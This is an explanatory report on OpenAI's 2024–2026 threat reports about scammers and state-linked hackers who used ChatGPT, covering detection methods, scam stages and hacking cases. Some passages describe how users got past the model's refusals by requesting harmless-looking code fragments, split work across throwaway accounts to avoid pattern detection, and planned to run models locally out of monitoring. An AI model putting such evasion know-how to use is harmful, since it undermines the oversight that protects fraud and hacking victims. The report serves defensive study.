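# OpenAI's threat reports on AI-enabled scams and state-linked hacking, 2024 to 2025

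## What the reports are and what OpenAI could see

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publishes threat reports about malicious activity that it found and stopped on its own service. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it published five that deal with hacking, three of which also cover fraud. Their subjects include scam centers in Cambodia and hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian governments. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about the hackers in all five reports: ChatGPT had helped them with work they could already do but had given them no new abilities. That conclusion applies to the models of 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and does not extend to the systems of late 2026.

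### The five reports

The series began on 14 February 2024 with a short OpenAI post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to remove five hacking groups from its service, two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. All five were state-linked, meaning that investigators connect them, with varying confidence, to a government. Microsoft's companion post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), gave the technical detail.

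OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May 2024, covered only propaganda. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) followed on 9 October and covered propaganda and hacking, but no scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published on 21 February 2025, was the first in the series to include fraud. The last two reports share a title. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) came out on 5 June, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), subtitled "an update", came out on 7 October. In the release notice for the October report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

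Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, is an author of all four longer reports. According to his biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he was previously the first head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyzes online manipulation, and then led threat intelligence at Meta. That background shaped much of the reports, including their format.

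### From a lead to a ban

OpenAI was most open about its leads in October 2024, when it stated the origin of each of its eleven cases. Four came from its own investigations, and four came from public reporting by others, including Meta, Microsoft and researchers at Clemson University. The other three, which were the hacking cases, came from private tips.

Most of the hacking material involves tips from outside OpenAI. For the first report, Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 hacking and criminal groups, spotted activity from infrastructure it had already linked to known groups and told OpenAI. A year later, a tip from an industry partner led OpenAI to accounts with possible North Korean ties. In the same report, a tip from Meta led it to a task scam, a fraud that offers high pay for trivial online tasks and then demands payment before victims can withdraw their supposed earnings.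 OpenAI sometimes finds hackers without outside help. In June 2025, it credited its own detection system with finding a Russian-speaking malware developer. But the reports probably overrepresent hacking groups that other companies already knew about.

Investigators then look for technical or behavioral links between accounts. In 2024 a Chinese group sent OpenAI employees phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or get malicious software installed. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind those emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used it too. In a case from October 2025, a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Behavioral links include prompts in Chinese that arrive during mainland Chinese business hours. OpenAI uses its own models to translate, sort and summarize the conversations.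 OpenAI says this cut some steps from days to minutes, though the work still needed human judgment throughout.

Identifying who is behind the accounts is harder, and OpenAI often relies on others' assessments. For all three hacking cases of October 2024, it relied on an assessment from an unnamed "credible source". In October 2025, OpenAI listed several signs that pointed to North Korea in one case, including the operators' language, their time zones and an overlap with a report by the security firm Trellix, but declined to make the attribution itself.

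OpenAI then bans the accounts and usually shares some information with other companies. While watching suspected North Korean hackers debug their code, OpenAI noticed web addresses hosting malicious programs that security vendors did not seem to know about. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the programs. In another case, after OpenAI shared its findings about a scam network, Meta replied that the activity seemed to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". A ban does not necessarily end an operation, and OpenAI acknowledged that large scam centers very often try to start again with a few changes to their behavior.

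### Actor, behavior, completions, impact

OpenAI writes up most cases from October 2024 onward under four headings. It adapted the first three from the "ABC" framework that Graphika uses for propaganda (actor, behavior, content), replacing "content" with "completions", the term for what a language model returns in response to a prompt. The actor part covers whom OpenAI banned and how sure it is of their identity, the behavior part covers how they worked (on ChatGPT and elsewhere), and the completions part covers what they obtained from the model. Write-ups of hacking cases often also include a table that sorts the requests into categories Microsoft proposed in February 2024 as an addition to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. For example, a request for the default password of an industrial router goes under "LLM-informed reconnaissance".

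OpenAI measures impact, the fourth heading, differently for propaganda, scams and hacking. For propaganda it uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far material spread among real people. For scams it looks for signs that victims paid. For hacking it mostly assesses uplift, the extra ability, speed or scale that an attacker gains from AI compared with the tools available without it. OpenAI usually finds incremental uplift, meaning that AI makes known methods faster or cheaper without making new ones possible. It reports finding no novel capability, which would be something the attacker could not have done with publicly available resources. A hacking case can therefore include a confident statement about capability but no information about how many computers the group broke into.

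### What OpenAI sees and what it misses

OpenAI sees prompts and outputs, which can reveal a lot because people paste so much into ChatGPT. Scammers who use it to translate their chats give OpenAI both sides of the conversation, including messages in which targets call the whole thing a scam. Hackers paste in broken code that contains the addresses of their control servers. The staff of one scam center, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places and to manage the accounts.

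In October 2024 OpenAI described what it could see as an "intermediate phase" of a group's work. By the time a group turns to ChatGPT, it usually has internet access, email addresses and social media accounts from other companies. It has not yet sent out the finished message or malware, which will travel over other companies' networks. So an AI company can see work in progress that an email provider or a social media platform never sees.

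OpenAI can no longer see what a user does with ChatGPT's output once the user copies it out of the chat window. When the result is a public post, investigators can search for the text online, and they often find it. They can rarely do this for private messages, payments or intrusions. One February 2025 case involved a romance-baiting scam, also called "pig butchering", in which the fraudster builds a false romantic relationship and steers the victim into a fake investment. The chats mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had made them. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could not independently assess whether the deceptive employment schemes it had found, in which people use false identities to get remote jobs, were successful. Its October 2025 report said that it could not verify any activity by the malware developer outside its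 own platform.

Outside evidence fills some of the gaps. Two scam operations happened to text an OpenAI investigator, who could then see the next steps of the fraud on WhatsApp. Victims also complain online, and partners such as Meta report back to OpenAI. But OpenAI still relies mainly on what the scammers themselves say. In a later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described a romance scam that seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day. It said that its primary evidence was what the scammers had typed and that it could not confirm the figures.

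### The gray zone

Many of the requests in these cases would look harmless on their own. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests, such as translation or debugging, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. The model's refusals help explain why so much activity falls there. The Russian-speaking developer in the October 2025 report asked for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and the model refused. The developer did get smaller pieces of code that a security tester might also have wanted, including some that could read the passwords saved in a browser. OpenAI thinks the developer likely assembled them into malware elsewhere.

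OpenAI therefore judges patterns of behavior instead of single requests. Blocking everyone who asks for a translation or for help with login code would mostly block ordinary users. The accounts in a scam network behave in a more recognizable way. They repeatedly translate incoming messages into Chinese and replies out of it. They may also give the model a biography for the supposed writer, including a job, hobbies and a sideline in online investment. Few honest users would make this whole set of requests, even though each message might be small talk about golf.

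This approach has weaknesses. The malware developer OpenAI caught in June 2025 used a temporary email address to open a new account for each small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account, so no single account showed much of a pattern. OpenAI connected the accounts anyway, but a more careful developer might have escaped. OpenAI's judgments are also hard for outsiders to check, because it mostly summarizes the prompts and does not release the full conversations.

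### Counting the cases

The table below sorts cases by what OpenAI wrote about the people behind them. Each case study in a report's table of contents counts as one case. The February 2024 post has no table of contents, so each of its five groups counts as one.

| Report | Scams | Deceptive employment | State-linked hacking | Other hacking | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
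| February 2024 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| October 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| February 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

"Everything else" consists mostly of covert influence operations, which promote political positions through fake personas or news sites, and includes a few cases of surveillance and spam. Some of the sorting is debatable. The state-linked column for October 2025 includes the Korean-language case that OpenAI would not firmly attribute, and deceptive employment has its own column even though OpenAI saw similarities to North Korean state schemes.

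OpenAI published its first scam case in February 2025, so only the three reports from that year can be used to compare scams and state-linked hacking directly. They contain four entries on each. These counts are almost useless for judging how common each is, because an entry can be almost any size. The only scam entry in the October 2025 report covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and the state-linked hacking entry in the June 2025 report covers two Chinese groups.

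OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. In October 2024 it described its cases as a sample meant to show the variety of activity it had stopped, and Microsoft had picked its five groups because they best represented the techniques it wanted the industry to track. The selection can change a lot between reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers only two Chinese propaganda campaigns, but its lack of scam cases doesn't show that scammers had stopped using ChatGPT.

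The reports also omit people OpenAI never caught. OpenAI conceded in its first report that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse, and it does not estimate in any of the reports how many it misses. People who use other companies' models are also absent, unless they used ChatGPT as well. The security technologist Bruce Schneier expected this last gap to grow. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called the June report a "brief window" because "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally", where no company can watch them. The Chinese hackers in that report were already using ChatGPT to set up models such as DeepSeek on their own machines.

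## Scams and fake job applicants

Most of the scammers in OpenAI's reports ran familiar frauds and used ChatGPT to translate and write messages. The February 2025 report describes one of these frauds, a task scam, from the job advertisement to the scammers' final excuse.

### A job writing fake reviews

The accounts behind this scam appeared to operate from Cambodia and mostly translated chat messages between Urdu and English. OpenAI worked out the scam's steps from those messages.

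A fake "recruiter" working for the scammers first advertised remote work on online forums, at rates such as $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' work. A fake "mentor" then contacted potential employees, claimed to work for a luxury brand and said the job was to post five-star reviews on the brand's website. The scammers had apparently set up imitation websites for several design, fashion and travel brands, and they used ChatGPT to proofread the text. If a target seemed uneasy, the mentor might claim to have been scammed once too, but say that this job was safe.

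The mentor then trained the target, usually on Telegram. The target got access to a "training account" and was expected to complete 25 to 35 reviews a day, while the account showed their earnings rising quickly. Some targets then received a "special" or "ultimate" review task with a larger bonus, and the mentor told them they were lucky to get it.

Once the earnings reached a certain level, the mentor asked for an "activation fee" to release them. The mentor urged targets who didn't have the money to borrow it from friends or family. If they refused, the mentor became more aggressive, compared them with more efficient workers and warned that they would lose everything they had earned. If they paid, the mentor made excuses for not releasing the earnings and often asked for another payment.

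In many of their messages, the scammers asked targets why they had stopped replying, and OpenAI thought the success rate was likely low. But some conversations and online complaints suggested that at least some victims had paid. Scammers can also tolerate a low success rate if each conversation takes little effort, and machine translation reduces that effort.

### Ping, zing and sting

In June 2025 OpenAI described another task scam, which it called "Wrong Number" because the scammers had texted one of its investigators. They sent the text to apparently random British mobile numbers. The scammers spoke Chinese, were probably in Cambodia, and used ChatGPT to talk to people in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole.

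OpenAI used this case to introduce a description of scams in three stages. The "ping" is the cold contact, the "zing" is the attempt to make the target enthusiastic, and the "sting" is the demand for money. In the fake-review scam, the job advertisement was the ping, the rising balance was part of the zing, and the activation fee was the sting. OpenAI later expanded the zing to include other emotions, such as panic or romantic attraction, and the sting to include taking valuable information.

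The ping, or opening message, in "Wrong Number" offered high pay for trivial work, including more than $5 for a single TikTok like. OpenAI found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or less than one cent each, so the scammers were offering more than 500 times the market price. A target could notice the inflated price without knowing who sent the message or whether AI wrote it.

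For the zing, the scammers showed people how much they had "earned" and sometimes paid them a small amount to build trust. They encouraged some victims to recruit others, even suggesting that they host dinners. One user asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which several characters discussed their earnings. The sting could be a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after joining, a "handling fee", or cryptocurrency that the victim had to buy and send to a "merchant". One message asked for only £20 worth of cryptocurrency.

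Some people did pay, since OpenAI saw conversations in which "employees" demanded refunds. It also found real users defending the supposed employers on social media. This may be because, according to public reports, some of these companies seem to have used part of new recruits' joining fees to pay existing recruits just enough to keep them involved.

ChatGPT played a larger role in the later conversations than in the introductions. The initial text message came from ChatGPT, but the standard WhatsApp follow-up apparently did not. Scammers can send everyone the same introduction, but then they have to understand and answer each target's replies. Using ChatGPT to translate in both directions let the "Wrong Number" operators work in languages they presumably didn't speak.

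### Golf, romance and investment

The operators of the romance-baiting scam from February 2025 also used ChatGPT mainly for translation. They seemed to speak mainly Chinese, but many of their chats were in Japanese or English. They typically targeted men who appeared to be over 40, often in the medical professions, and frequently replied to posts about golf, some of which were months or years old. Their accounts used pictures of young women, at least some of which they had probably copied from real models or influencers.

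OpenAI identified six stages:

1. The scammer commented on the target's public post, often ending with a question to encourage a reply.
2. The two then probably moved to direct messages, although OpenAI couldn't see exactly where the scammers used this text.
3. Within days, the scammer suggested a more secure messaging app, perhaps claiming not to trust social media.
4. The messages became affectionate and then intimate. If the target asked for photos, the scammer made excuses.
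5. The scammer boasted of making a lot of money from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, often thanks to a relative in finance, and offered to help the target do the same.
6. The scammer persuaded the victim to put money into a trading app, and invented fees or other obstacles when the victim tried to withdraw the "profits".

Scammers sometimes used ChatGPT for more than translation, such as replying in the voice of a flirty young woman. Many attempts failed. Some targets told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. But other chats mentioned large payments, which OpenAI took as a sign that the scammers had defrauded at least some of their targets.

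### Staged group chats and office work

In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning operations likely based in Cambodia and Nigeria that promoted fake investment firms. The operations advertised the firms online, used fake trading experts to invite people into private messaging groups, and then tried to get them to pay into fictitious trading platforms.

One of the Cambodian operations sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups named similarly to a real investment firm. An OpenAI investigator who received one of the texts saw about half a dozen accounts that appeared to be discussing investments. One played the expert, and the others played investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Eventually, the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer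 invest too. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers claimed that a competitor had falsely reported them.

A Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media ads and how to hide its location. It also pointed the model to a platform's public rules and asked whether its proposed ads complied. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its writing, probably because people online had come to see them as a sign of AI.

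Staff at the Myanmar scam center used ChatGPT to assign desks and beds, organize schedules, and draft internal announcements. Some also asked it about the criminal penalties for running online scams.

Office work of this kind can also show how a scam center treats its workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a network probably based in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking. Its users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't determine what had happened to any particular worker, but some of the people carrying out these scams may have been victims of forced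 labor.

The Poipet network also ran several kinds of fraud at once. It combined romance with fake investments, offered fake gambling bonuses, and impersonated police officers to demand fines. Because a single network can belong in several categories, counts of OpenAI's cases are even less informative.

OpenAI's overall view in October 2025 was that scammers were mostly adding AI to existing methods. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025) quotes Jack Stubbs, who investigates scams at OpenAI, calling most of the activity "prosaic". The cases support this description, but a prosaic use can still matter, because a team that can now hold conversations in six languages has many more potential victims for the same scam.

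### Does ChatGPT stop more scams than it helps?

People also use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that this happened "up to three times more often" than people used ChatGPT for scams. It also reported seeing the model help someone correctly identify the scam in every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report.

OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated the ratio, and the units are unclear. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from September 2025, compares people protecting themselves with attempts by scammers. Dreazen, summarizing a talk by Stubbs, compares "interactions" with attempts. These could give quite different results, because one scammer might hold a conversation of hundreds of messages, while someone checking a suspicious text might send only one. Any count of scam use would also miss gray-zone requests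 that nobody had connected to a scam.

The estimate also implies that a lot of people use ChatGPT for scams. OpenAI says users send around 15 million messages a month to check for scams. If both sides of the ratio count messages, and checks are at most three times as common, then scammers send at least 5 million messages a month. OpenAI has not published such a figure, and the true number could be very different if either side counts something else. Even so, a three-to-one ratio with millions of checks a month suggests that scam use is not rare.

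The ratio also does not show whether ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes. Many people who check a suspicious text would never have sent any money, while one successful scam can cost a victim thousands of dollars. A scammer can also send one AI-written message to many phones. The people most worried about scams may not be the ones checking. In a survey cited in the newsletter, 16% of older Americans had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36% of all adults.

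### Fake applicants for real jobs

In a deceptive employment scheme, a fake applicant seeks a real job, unlike in a task scam, where the job itself is fake. In its February 2025 case, OpenAI banned dozens of accounts connected to deceptive employment schemes and found that their operators had used ChatGPT at almost every stage of getting and keeping a job.

The operators invented applicants and wrote résumés, online profiles and cover letters for them, often tailored to a specific vacancy. They also invented people to act as references or recommend the applicants to employers. They appear to have used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioral questions during interviews, although OpenAI didn't see them using its speech tools.

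The operators still needed help from other people. A company usually sends a new remote employee a laptop, and it may become suspicious if that laptop connects from the wrong country. The operators therefore wrote social media posts to recruit people who would keep the laptops at home and let the operators control them remotely. They also used the posts to recruit people who would lend their identities so that the applicants could pass background checks.

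Some of the applicants seem to have been hired. OpenAI saw the operators using ChatGPT to write code, message coworkers, and invent excuses for avoiding video calls, working strange hours or logging in from countries where they weren't supposed to be. This evidence doesn't show how many jobs they got or how much they earned.

By June 2025, the schemes had become more automated. OpenAI found people using scripts to produce résumés in bulk, giving each invented applicant a consistent work history, education and references. It also identified two likely groups of users: core operators, who worked on the automation and looked for contractors, and the contractors, who filled in applications and asked about their pay and which identities to use. Some of the contractors may have been in Africa. The core operators were also recruiting people in North America to host laptops.

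The core operators researched ways to feed video into live calls, which could help them get through identity checks. Users also asked for help making company laptops appear to be in the right country, and for tools to move the mouse automatically or keep a computer awake. OpenAI noted that using ChatGPT at each step exposed more of the operation to its investigators.

In both cases, the behavior was consistent with schemes that other investigators had linked to North Korea. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) explains that North Korean IT workers have posed as Americans for years to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. Their salaries help fund the government's missile program, and some workers also collect intellectual property and sensitive data. The same fake job application can therefore serve fraud, sanctions evasion and espionage.

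But OpenAI could not determine the operators' nationalities or locations in either case. The tools that hide a worker's location from an employer can also hide it from OpenAI. Contractors make identification even harder, because they may not be from the same country as the people in charge. These cases are therefore best treated as suspected state activity.

Authorities have since arrested or charged 39 people over a North Korean scheme of this type in the US and the UK, according to the OECD's *North Korean IT Workers Use AI for Fraudulent Remote Employment* (2026), an entry in an online database of AI incidents. The workers reportedly used ChatGPT for interview answers and other AI tools to alter their faces. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't establish that these were the people OpenAI had banned.

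### Automation and advertising in 2026

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", a scam that relied more heavily on automation. It targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's API, which lets customers build the company's models into their own software.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", and aimed them at men interested in topics such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted before sending him to Telegram. There, human operators and automated messages continued the conversation. The scammers invited the men to join a dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated fictitious customers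 on winning prizes.

From this point, the scheme resembled a task scam. A human "mentor" used ChatGPT to pressure the target into completing a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. The scammers then invented a final fee to extract one larger payment, which they called the "kill". They also had ChatGPT produce daily reports estimating each victim's "kill" value. After taking as much as they could, they blocked the victim on Telegram.

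OpenAI thought "Date Bait" was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. The operation may have taken in thousands of dollars a day, but this is unconfirmed. These claims are larger than those in the 2025 cases, where the evidence mostly concerned individual payments. It is unclear how much of the money was due to automation, since people still handled the later stages.

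"False Witness", in the same report, targeted people who had already lost money to scams. The scammers posed as at least six fake law firms that could recover the victims' losses, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They promised not to charge anything until they had recovered all the money, but then asked for deposits, consultation fees or a 15% "service fee" upfront. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere, but they still used it most often to translate messages. Their chats suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI again couldn't confirm this. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the scam.

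OpenAI doubted that AI-generated content was the main reason some operations did better than others. Its clearest evidence came from a propaganda operation. Posts that the operation had generated in the same batch received anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, probably depending on which accounts posted them. OpenAI thought targeted advertising had been a key factor for "Date Bait", but acknowledged that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably. The effects of distribution and AI are also hard to separate in these cases, because the "Date Bait" scammers used ChatGPT to write their ads and a chatbot to handle the people who clicked on them.

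## State-linked hackers

The state-linked hackers in OpenAI's reports sometimes used ChatGPT for translation, as the scammers did, but they also used it to look things up and debug code. By 2025 some were looking for ways to automate their attacks. OpenAI continued to conclude that its models had given them no new abilities, but it changed the wording of that conclusion in ways that affect its meaning.

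### February 2024: five known groups

Microsoft already tracked all five groups in the first report. The company names hacking groups after types of weather, with one type for each country, so both Chinese groups are "Typhoons". Other security companies have their own names for the same groups. Forest Blizzard, for example, is better known as Fancy Bear or APT28.

Forest Blizzard belongs to Russian military intelligence and has targeted many organizations connected to the war in Ukraine. It asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, and Microsoft thought the questions might relate to conventional military operations there. It also asked for help with simple scripts, short programs that automate a task.

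Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had been posing as universities and nonprofits to get experts on North Korea to share their views. It used OpenAI's models to identify these experts and to draft text that was probably for phishing emails. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, used the models to write phishing emails. One was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. The group also asked the models how to avoid detection on computers it had broken into.

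Charcoal Typhoon, whose targets were mostly in Asia, researched companies and security tools, wrote scripts, and translated messages, probably to manipulate people. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of targeting American defense contractors, used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people and other hacking groups. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

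Microsoft thought both Chinese groups were still exploring what the technology could do. It had found no significant attacks that used the models and described AI as "another productivity tool" for hackers.

OpenAI concluded from earlier tests by outside cybersecurity experts that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do with public tools that didn't use AI. It described the five groups' activity only as consistent with that finding.

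According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, the experts who tested GPT-4 found that it could explain some security flaws if the source code was short enough to process at once. It did poorly at building exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. For phishing, it struggled to list targets or use recent information, but it could draft realistic messages when the tester supplied background on the target. OpenAI thought GPT-4 might also speed up some work, such as summarizing data collected in an attack.

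### October 2024: one Chinese and two Iranian groups

SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group that emerged in 2023, sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with some problems. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while it installed malware that could take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI's security systems kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, although the hackers had also written to personal addresses.

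SweetSpecter asked ChatGPT about vulnerabilities in various applications and ways to exploit a prominent carmaker's systems. It also asked which themes would interest government employees and what to call an attachment so that email filters wouldn't block it. OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to have given the group "novel capabilities or directions" that it couldn't have found in public resources.

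CyberAv3ngers, which public reports connect to the Revolutionary Guard, attacks the controllers that run equipment in water systems, factories and power plants. It broke into controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. The group often gets in through default or weak passwords.

The group asked ChatGPT for default passwords and for lists of electricity companies and common industrial routers in Jordan. OpenAI noted that an attacker would once have used a search engine for much of this. The group also asked how to disguise malicious code and extract passwords from computers. It asked about some software that earlier public reports had not connected with it, which gave defenders an idea of what it might attack next. OpenAI again found no novel capability, but this group could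 cause serious harm without one, because a default password can be enough to interfere with a town's water supply.

STORM-0817 was developing malware for Android phones. OpenAI described the group as based in Iran but did not name a government body behind it. The group used ChatGPT to help debug the malware and build the server that would receive data from infected phones. The malware was "relatively rudimentary", but its code could collect contacts, call logs, screenshots, files and the phone's location. The group also worked on a tool to gather details about an Instagram account's followers, and it seems to have tested the tool on an Iranian journalist who had criticized the government. It translated the LinkedIn profiles of people at a Pakistani cybersecurity center into Persian.

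In its summary of the October 2024 report, OpenAI said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware. It again compared the cases with a model assessment, this time of GPT-4o, which it did not think had materially advanced the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities.

### February and June 2025: North Korean and Chinese groups

Some of the accounts in the February 2025 case behaved like Emerald Sleet, one of the groups OpenAI had banned a year earlier. Others may have belonged to a second North Korean group, Stardust Chollima, also called APT38. OpenAI described both connections as potential. If the first is correct, Emerald Sleet returned to ChatGPT after the ban.

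These users combined hacking with an interest in cryptocurrency, which OpenAI considered typical of North Korean groups. They asked for help with tools for guessing the passwords to remote computers and with phishing messages for cryptocurrency investors and traders. OpenAI said the model's responses were either refusals or offered no novel capability. The clearest documented effect of the group's use of ChatGPT was to expose its own malware, whose addresses appeared in the chat while one user was debugging code for Macs.

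The June 2025 case covered two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda (APT5) and Vixen Panda (APT15). OpenAI linked the accounts to them through shared infrastructure. Some users looked for public information about US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground stations, and the networks that carry classified American information. Others did routine technical work, such as configuring firewalls and building apps, or asked for scripts to guess passwords and scan servers. One wrote code to control a fleet of Android phones that would post and "like" content on social media.

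Another user researched how to automate penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A language model would read the results of a network scan and propose a command, then use its output to propose the next. The model would thus choose a series of steps instead of only answering questions. OpenAI didn't report that the user had got such a system working. It said the investigation had given it "unusually broad visibility" into the hackers' work, but it had found no evidence of capabilities they couldn't have obtained from public resources.

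Hacking also came up in two cases that OpenAI put in other categories. In June 2025 it described "VAGue Focus", a probably Chinese operation whose members posed as journalists and consultants to gather intelligence. They asked such basic questions about hacking tools that OpenAI thought they had little expertise. In a surveillance case from February 2025, a user claimed, in what looked like a performance review, to have produced phishing emails for clients in China. OpenAI saw no sign that the user had written them with AI.

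### October 2025: the Korean-language operators

OpenAI did not attribute the Korean-language accounts in its October 2025 report, although the signs were consistent with North Korea. The accounts overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions described in a Trellix report. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware in that campaign, so the overlap suggests a possible link between the people involved but not that ChatGPT contributed to the attacks.

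Each account seemed to have its own job, such as setting up a private network or adapting a browser extension for Apple's app store. Many were active during the same short periods. The users also worked on code to steal passwords saved in browsers, built fake versions of the pages that check whether a visitor is human, and drafted phishing emails in Korean. The emails were often about cryptocurrency and looked like messages from a government agency or a financial company. OpenAI said that many of the requests could have been either harmless or malicious, and that it had found no evidence of new capabilities "beyond what is already publicly available".

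### October 2025: phishing and malware in Chinese

The other state-linked case in that report involved Chinese-speaking hackers. Their activity overlapped with that of a group that the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388 and another firm, Proofpoint, calls UNK_DROPPITCH. Besides the email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, OpenAI pointed to the hackers' targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organizations associated with ethnic and political groups that criticize the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought this was consistent with work for Chinese intelligence, a weaker claim than that a particular agency ran the operation.

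The hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in English, Japanese, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The model usually produced a short, polite email from a supposed academic, industry contact or conference organizer. The hackers then often asked it to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a specific institution. But they left in some obvious mistakes, such as signatures with implausible placeholder contact details.

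They also used ChatGPT to write and fix malware. Much of this work concerned the connection between an infected computer and the server that controls it. They asked for help encrypting the traffic, making it look like ordinary web traffic, and handling large messages without crashing. They also asked how to run commands remotely, check for antivirus software, and make the code harder to recognize. Some of the code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick, which suggests that the group was using ChatGPT to work on its main malware.

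OpenAI considered the hackers technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed fine details of an encryption method but used a single fixed key, which protects the traffic only weakly. OpenAI described their prototypes as consistent with malware of low to medium maturity.

The hackers also researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to automate phishing on a large scale. They seemed to have in mind a system that would analyze web pages, compile a list of people to email, and write each of them a message on a subject likely to interest them. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, a news report based partly on a call with OpenAI's investigators, described a phishing automation that "would ultimately run on DeepSeek". OpenAI's own account, however, said it could not confirm that the hackers had gone ahead with any automation, or which model they used if they did.

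OpenAI concluded that the hackers had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". It said the likely benefits were fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed. It saw no evidence that the model had enabled anything beyond "well-documented public techniques".

### Russian-speaking malware developers

OpenAI also banned Russian-speaking malware developers in June and October 2025 but did not tie either case to a state. Speaking Russian is weak evidence of working for the Russian government, and both cases looked more like ordinary cybercrime.

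The developer in the June case, which OpenAI called "ScopeCreep", hid malware in a fake version of a popular tool that adds a crosshair to video games. The malware could steal passwords and browser sessions, and it alerted the developer on Telegram when it infected a new computer. The developer used ChatGPT to help fix errors in several parts of the program, which OpenAI thought was an attempt to work faster. OpenAI worked with the site hosting the fake tool to remove it. The malware had probably infected some real users, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely and did not consider its features particularly novel.

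In the October case, OpenAI found evidence of the activity in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. The operator was building tools to control other people's computers and to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Unlike the June developer, who kept changing accounts, this one used a few accounts and returned to the same code in several conversations. Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for help automating simple chores, such as generating passwords or filling in job applications. OpenAI found no novel capabilities in this case either.

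### Three versions of the conclusion

The table below shows how OpenAI worded its conclusion in each state-linked case.

| Report | Case | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | All five groups | Activity consistent with tests in which GPT-4 offered "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public non-AI tools |
| October 2024 | SweetSpecter | No apparent "novel capabilities or directions" unavailable from public resources |
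| October 2024 | CyberAv3ngers | No "novel capability, resource, or information"; only incremental capabilities "already achievable" with public non-AI tools |
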